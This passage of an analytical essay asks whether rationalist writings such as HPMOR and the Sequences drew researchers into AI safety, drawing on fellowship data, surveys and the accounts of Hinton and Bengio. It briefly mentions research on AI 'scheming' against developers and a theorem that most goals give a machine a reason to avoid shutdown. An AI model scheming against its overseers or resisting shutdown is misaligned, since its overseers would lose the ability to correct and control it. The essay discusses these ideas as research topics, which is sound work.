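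This argument works if the ratio is what matters. If the number of years left before very powerful systems arrive matters instead, 500 more people building them is bad, however many others went into safety. Another commenter objected that some safety work makes current models reliable enough to deploy without making later ones safe, so even the recruits in safety jobs may not all count as gains. The eight-to-one figure also describes people who chose a safety fellowship, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio among readers of a Harry Potter novel. One participant thought that recruitment has probably done more harm than good so far if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic is counted among its effects.

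Finally, fifty people who learned the subject from the same essays are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Turner thinks many LessWrong users shared his confusion about reward. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who worry about papers on "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers. Most of these papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in one close community. The group compares the danger to research on ape language fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into what the apes did. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a similar complaint about *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out step by step what a network is computing. He calls it "misguided" and blames its popularity on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers.

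Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for his new team, told Transformer that it is "so much easier" to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can also keep a field narrow, because a field that began with one readership will go on hiring from it.

### The case that they did

The Sequences could influence established researchers who disliked them or didn't know they existed. Some readers took degrees in machine learning, got jobs in it and wrote ordinary papers, which their colleagues then judged. If this happened often, the poor standing of the original essays mattered less each year, because fewer people needed to go back to them.

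If each extra recruit persuades g established researchers to take up the subject, the gain becomes N × s × (1 − c) × (1 + g). With g = 1, the gain doubles from 50 to 100, and a d of 0.5 per cent no longer cancels it.

Some evidence suggests that persuasion works this way. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which draws partly on a 2022 survey of ML researchers, concludes that the best first reading to send a researcher is a paper the academic community has already accepted. That advice rests largely on Hobbhahn's conversations, so it isn't independent of his view that academics ignore blog posts. But in the 2010s, the people most eager to write such papers already believed the argument. The 2022 survey also found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more worried about advanced AI than their seniors. Recruits may therefore have had more luck persuading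 their peers than senior researchers.

Alex Turner is the best-documented case of a reader of rationalist writing who went on to publish research. He turned into a theorem the claim that most goals give a machine a reason to stay switched on, so a NeurIPS reviewer could check the proof without having any opinion of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

Turner's paper is an odd success to credit to the writings, since he has regrets about it. People who would have laughed at the argument in a blog post accepted it in a respectable format, along with a mistaken assumption. His work on steering vectors is a better example of uptake because other researchers can test what the method does, but it has little to do with what Yudkowsky taught.

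A second chain of influence runs through Nanda to interpretability, which he now works on at Google DeepMind. Academics who study how computers process language have begun to take up mechanistic interpretability. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe give the reasons: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Saphra is also the one who compared the alignment community to a religion looking for converts. So students and money did draw in established researchers, but it is less clear whether those researchers were persuaded of anything. Some of their colleagues complain that the eager newcomers keep rediscovering methods the field already had. Nanda is also only one of several people behind the growth of interpretability, and Olah, who taught him, doesn't trace his own start to HPMOR.

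The largest figures come from Kidd's case. In four years MATS has had 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors, and its fellows have co-written over 150 papers with more than 7,400 citations. That averages about 50 citations a paper, more than any 2008 blog post about AI risk has received in the academic literature. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If HPMOR deserves even a small part of the credit for Kidd's work, and Kidd part of the credit for MATS, the novel has had a considerable effect on the field.

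Still, Stanford students started the programme and Kidd joined after going through its pilot, so it would have existed without him, though perhaps on a smaller scale. The citation total also doesn't show who cited the papers. If most citations come from other safety researchers, the papers have made the field bigger without making it more respectable to outsiders.

The writings may also have reached people through Bostrom. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, *Superintelligence* took worries about extinction from the "depths of the rationalist blogosphere" to the New York Times bestseller list. If so, someone like Hobbhahn counts partly as a recruit of Yudkowsky's writings, though he would never appear in s. Bostrom plainly learned from the rationalists, but he could probably have written some version of the book without them, since he had published his example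 of a machine that turns everything into paperclips in 2003, before the first of the Sequences.

### The case that they did not

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural networks, are among the most senior people ever to take up the cause, and both say they changed their minds because of what AI systems could do. The alarm they expressed in 2023 did more for the subject's standing than any number of graduate students could.

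Hinton has explained several times why he changed his mind. At a conference, he said he had been trying to work out how analogue computers could run large language models on 30 watts, about what a brain uses, instead of megawatts (Digital Watch, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*). In the process, he became convinced that digital computation has an advantage over brains. A digital model can be copied exactly, and the copies can share what each of them learns. He also told The Spectator Australia that he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He had "always kind of ignored the existential threat before". In an interview that Fortune (2023) quotes, he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

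Hinton had therefore at least heard of the threat, but one explained joke persuaded him after fifteen years of essays had not. He left Google partly to give warnings, but he was also 75 and had decided to retire anyway, as Sara Brown of MIT Sloan also reported at the time.

Bengio's reasons are similar. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he writes that for most of his career he hadn't thought about harmful uses of his work because the results "seemed so far from human capabilities". He had also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of machines smarter than people. When ChatGPT came out, he had a "visceral" reaction, according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, and he needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust. A BBC headline exaggerated this by saying he felt "lost" over his life's work, which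 Bengio says he never told anyone. He wanted to explain how sensible colleagues with the same values could disagree so strongly about the danger.

These are also personal accounts, and deserve the same suspicion as Soares's two versions of how he found LessWrong. A famous scientist has good reason to remember being persuaded by evidence rather than by a blog. But both men were speaking within months of changing their minds in 2023, and their accounts fit the dates, since the change followed improvements in the systems rather than in the arguments.

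There is a small possibility that the recruits influenced Hinton indirectly. Around March 2023 he talked to people who were already frightened, and they encouraged him to go public. One appears in the transcript as "Roger Gross", presumably Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at Hinton's own university. Nothing in the account connects Grosse with LessWrong. Still, Hinton could find other worried researchers to talk to in 2023, which would have been harder in 2008, and the recruits may have contributed to that change.

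The same testimony also weakens the other side's case. If Bengio ignored the danger because his programs were too weak to be dangerous, then Yudkowsky's style had little to do with it, and a polite paper by a professor might not have persuaded him either. In their testimony, neither man mentions being put off by rationalists. Two people aren't enough to determine d, but it looks close to zero for these two, whose absence would have hurt the field most.

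*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a world without Yudkowsky's influence in which Hinton and Russell never worry about AI either. This seems doubtful in Hinton's case. His own explanation suggests that he would have worried anyway once a model explained a joke to him, though without DeepMind and OpenAI such a model might have come later.

The other argument against is that newcomers now arrive by other routes. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people should prepare for a job. They mentioned BlueDot Impact's introductory courses most, followed by several fellowships, including MATS. HPMOR's absence is unsurprising, since few people would name a novel when asked about training. But a route with courses, mentors and a stipend differs from the one Turner took in 2017, studying alone from a reading list.

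*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes and preliminarily estimates that about 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety. That would be about 480 people, in a field that grew from roughly 400 to 1,100 between 2022 and 2025. The comparison is loose, because some of them joined the field before 2022 and others may still have been fellows. Even so, more than half of the newcomers could easily have been through these fellowships.

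That still doesn't make the fellowships the reason people came. A novel or a friend can draw someone in before they join a fellowship, so the same person can belong to both counts, as Kidd does. The people running the fellowships don't know their own c either. The person who wrote the study of fellows was still looking for help with that question.

The writings have become less important as a starting point. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 39 per cent of respondents said LessWrong had introduced them to the movement, but by 2024 its share had fallen to single figures. Bergal thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more often encounter the subject directly. Her survey supports the claim that groups and programmes had overtaken the writings by about 2022, though it was run by a funder asking people about things it had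 funded.

All this shows that the writings recruit a smaller share of researchers than they used to, but their recruits may still have made up for their weak standing. Some of the people who built the newer routes into the field came to it through the writings, and what the writings contributed in 2010 still counts even though the field now recruits elsewhere.

### How close should the field stay to its old communities?

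If association with a community puts researchers off, the field can try to distance itself from that community. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked 54 AI safety experts about doing this, for a meeting of effective altruism organisers, and 19 answered. A majority agreed that most organisations carrying the effective altruism brand should drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. A majority also wanted separate student groups for effective altruism and AI safety at the top 20 universities, but they weren't sure about the top 100, which presumably have fewer students to fill two groups.

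Most respondents said that engaging with effective altruism generally improved someone's safety work, because it taught them to reason carefully, set priorities and take risks seriously. The drawbacks they named were "bad associations", such as seeming like a cult, and the movement's tendency to steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work. When asked how outsiders doing important safety work saw the movement, respondents were evenly split between favourably and unfavourably, with several in the middle.

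The same experts said the field most needed information security specialists, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising PhD students. Several wanted more senior people with credentials that outsiders would recognise. If weak standing kept anyone out of the field, it would have been these people.

Nineteen people is a very small sample, and Justen and colleagues warn that it is best read as representing the experts whom experienced staff at the Centre know well. An expert who strongly dislikes effective altruists was unlikely to be on the list or to reply. The respondents' wish to drop the brand is more striking because it came from people friendly to the movement.

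Nobody asked them the same questions about the rationalist community, and the more recent evidence on that is journalism. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported in late 2025 that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays and HPMOR with their decision to join the field. It also reported that much of the field's discussion still takes place on LessWrong, alongside posts on transhumanism and what the magazine calls techno-eugenics. The site's more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong first. Doing alignment research for a living isn't enough, so even a professor in the field has to earn that trust to join.

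Separating the field from the blog would have done more harm than good in 2010, when the blog was almost the only way in and the field might have had nobody in it otherwise. The field would lose much less by separating now, because a student can take a BlueDot course, apply to MATS and publish at NeurIPS without reading any Yudkowsky. Saphra says that university departments are "not hurting for students" who want to work on safety.
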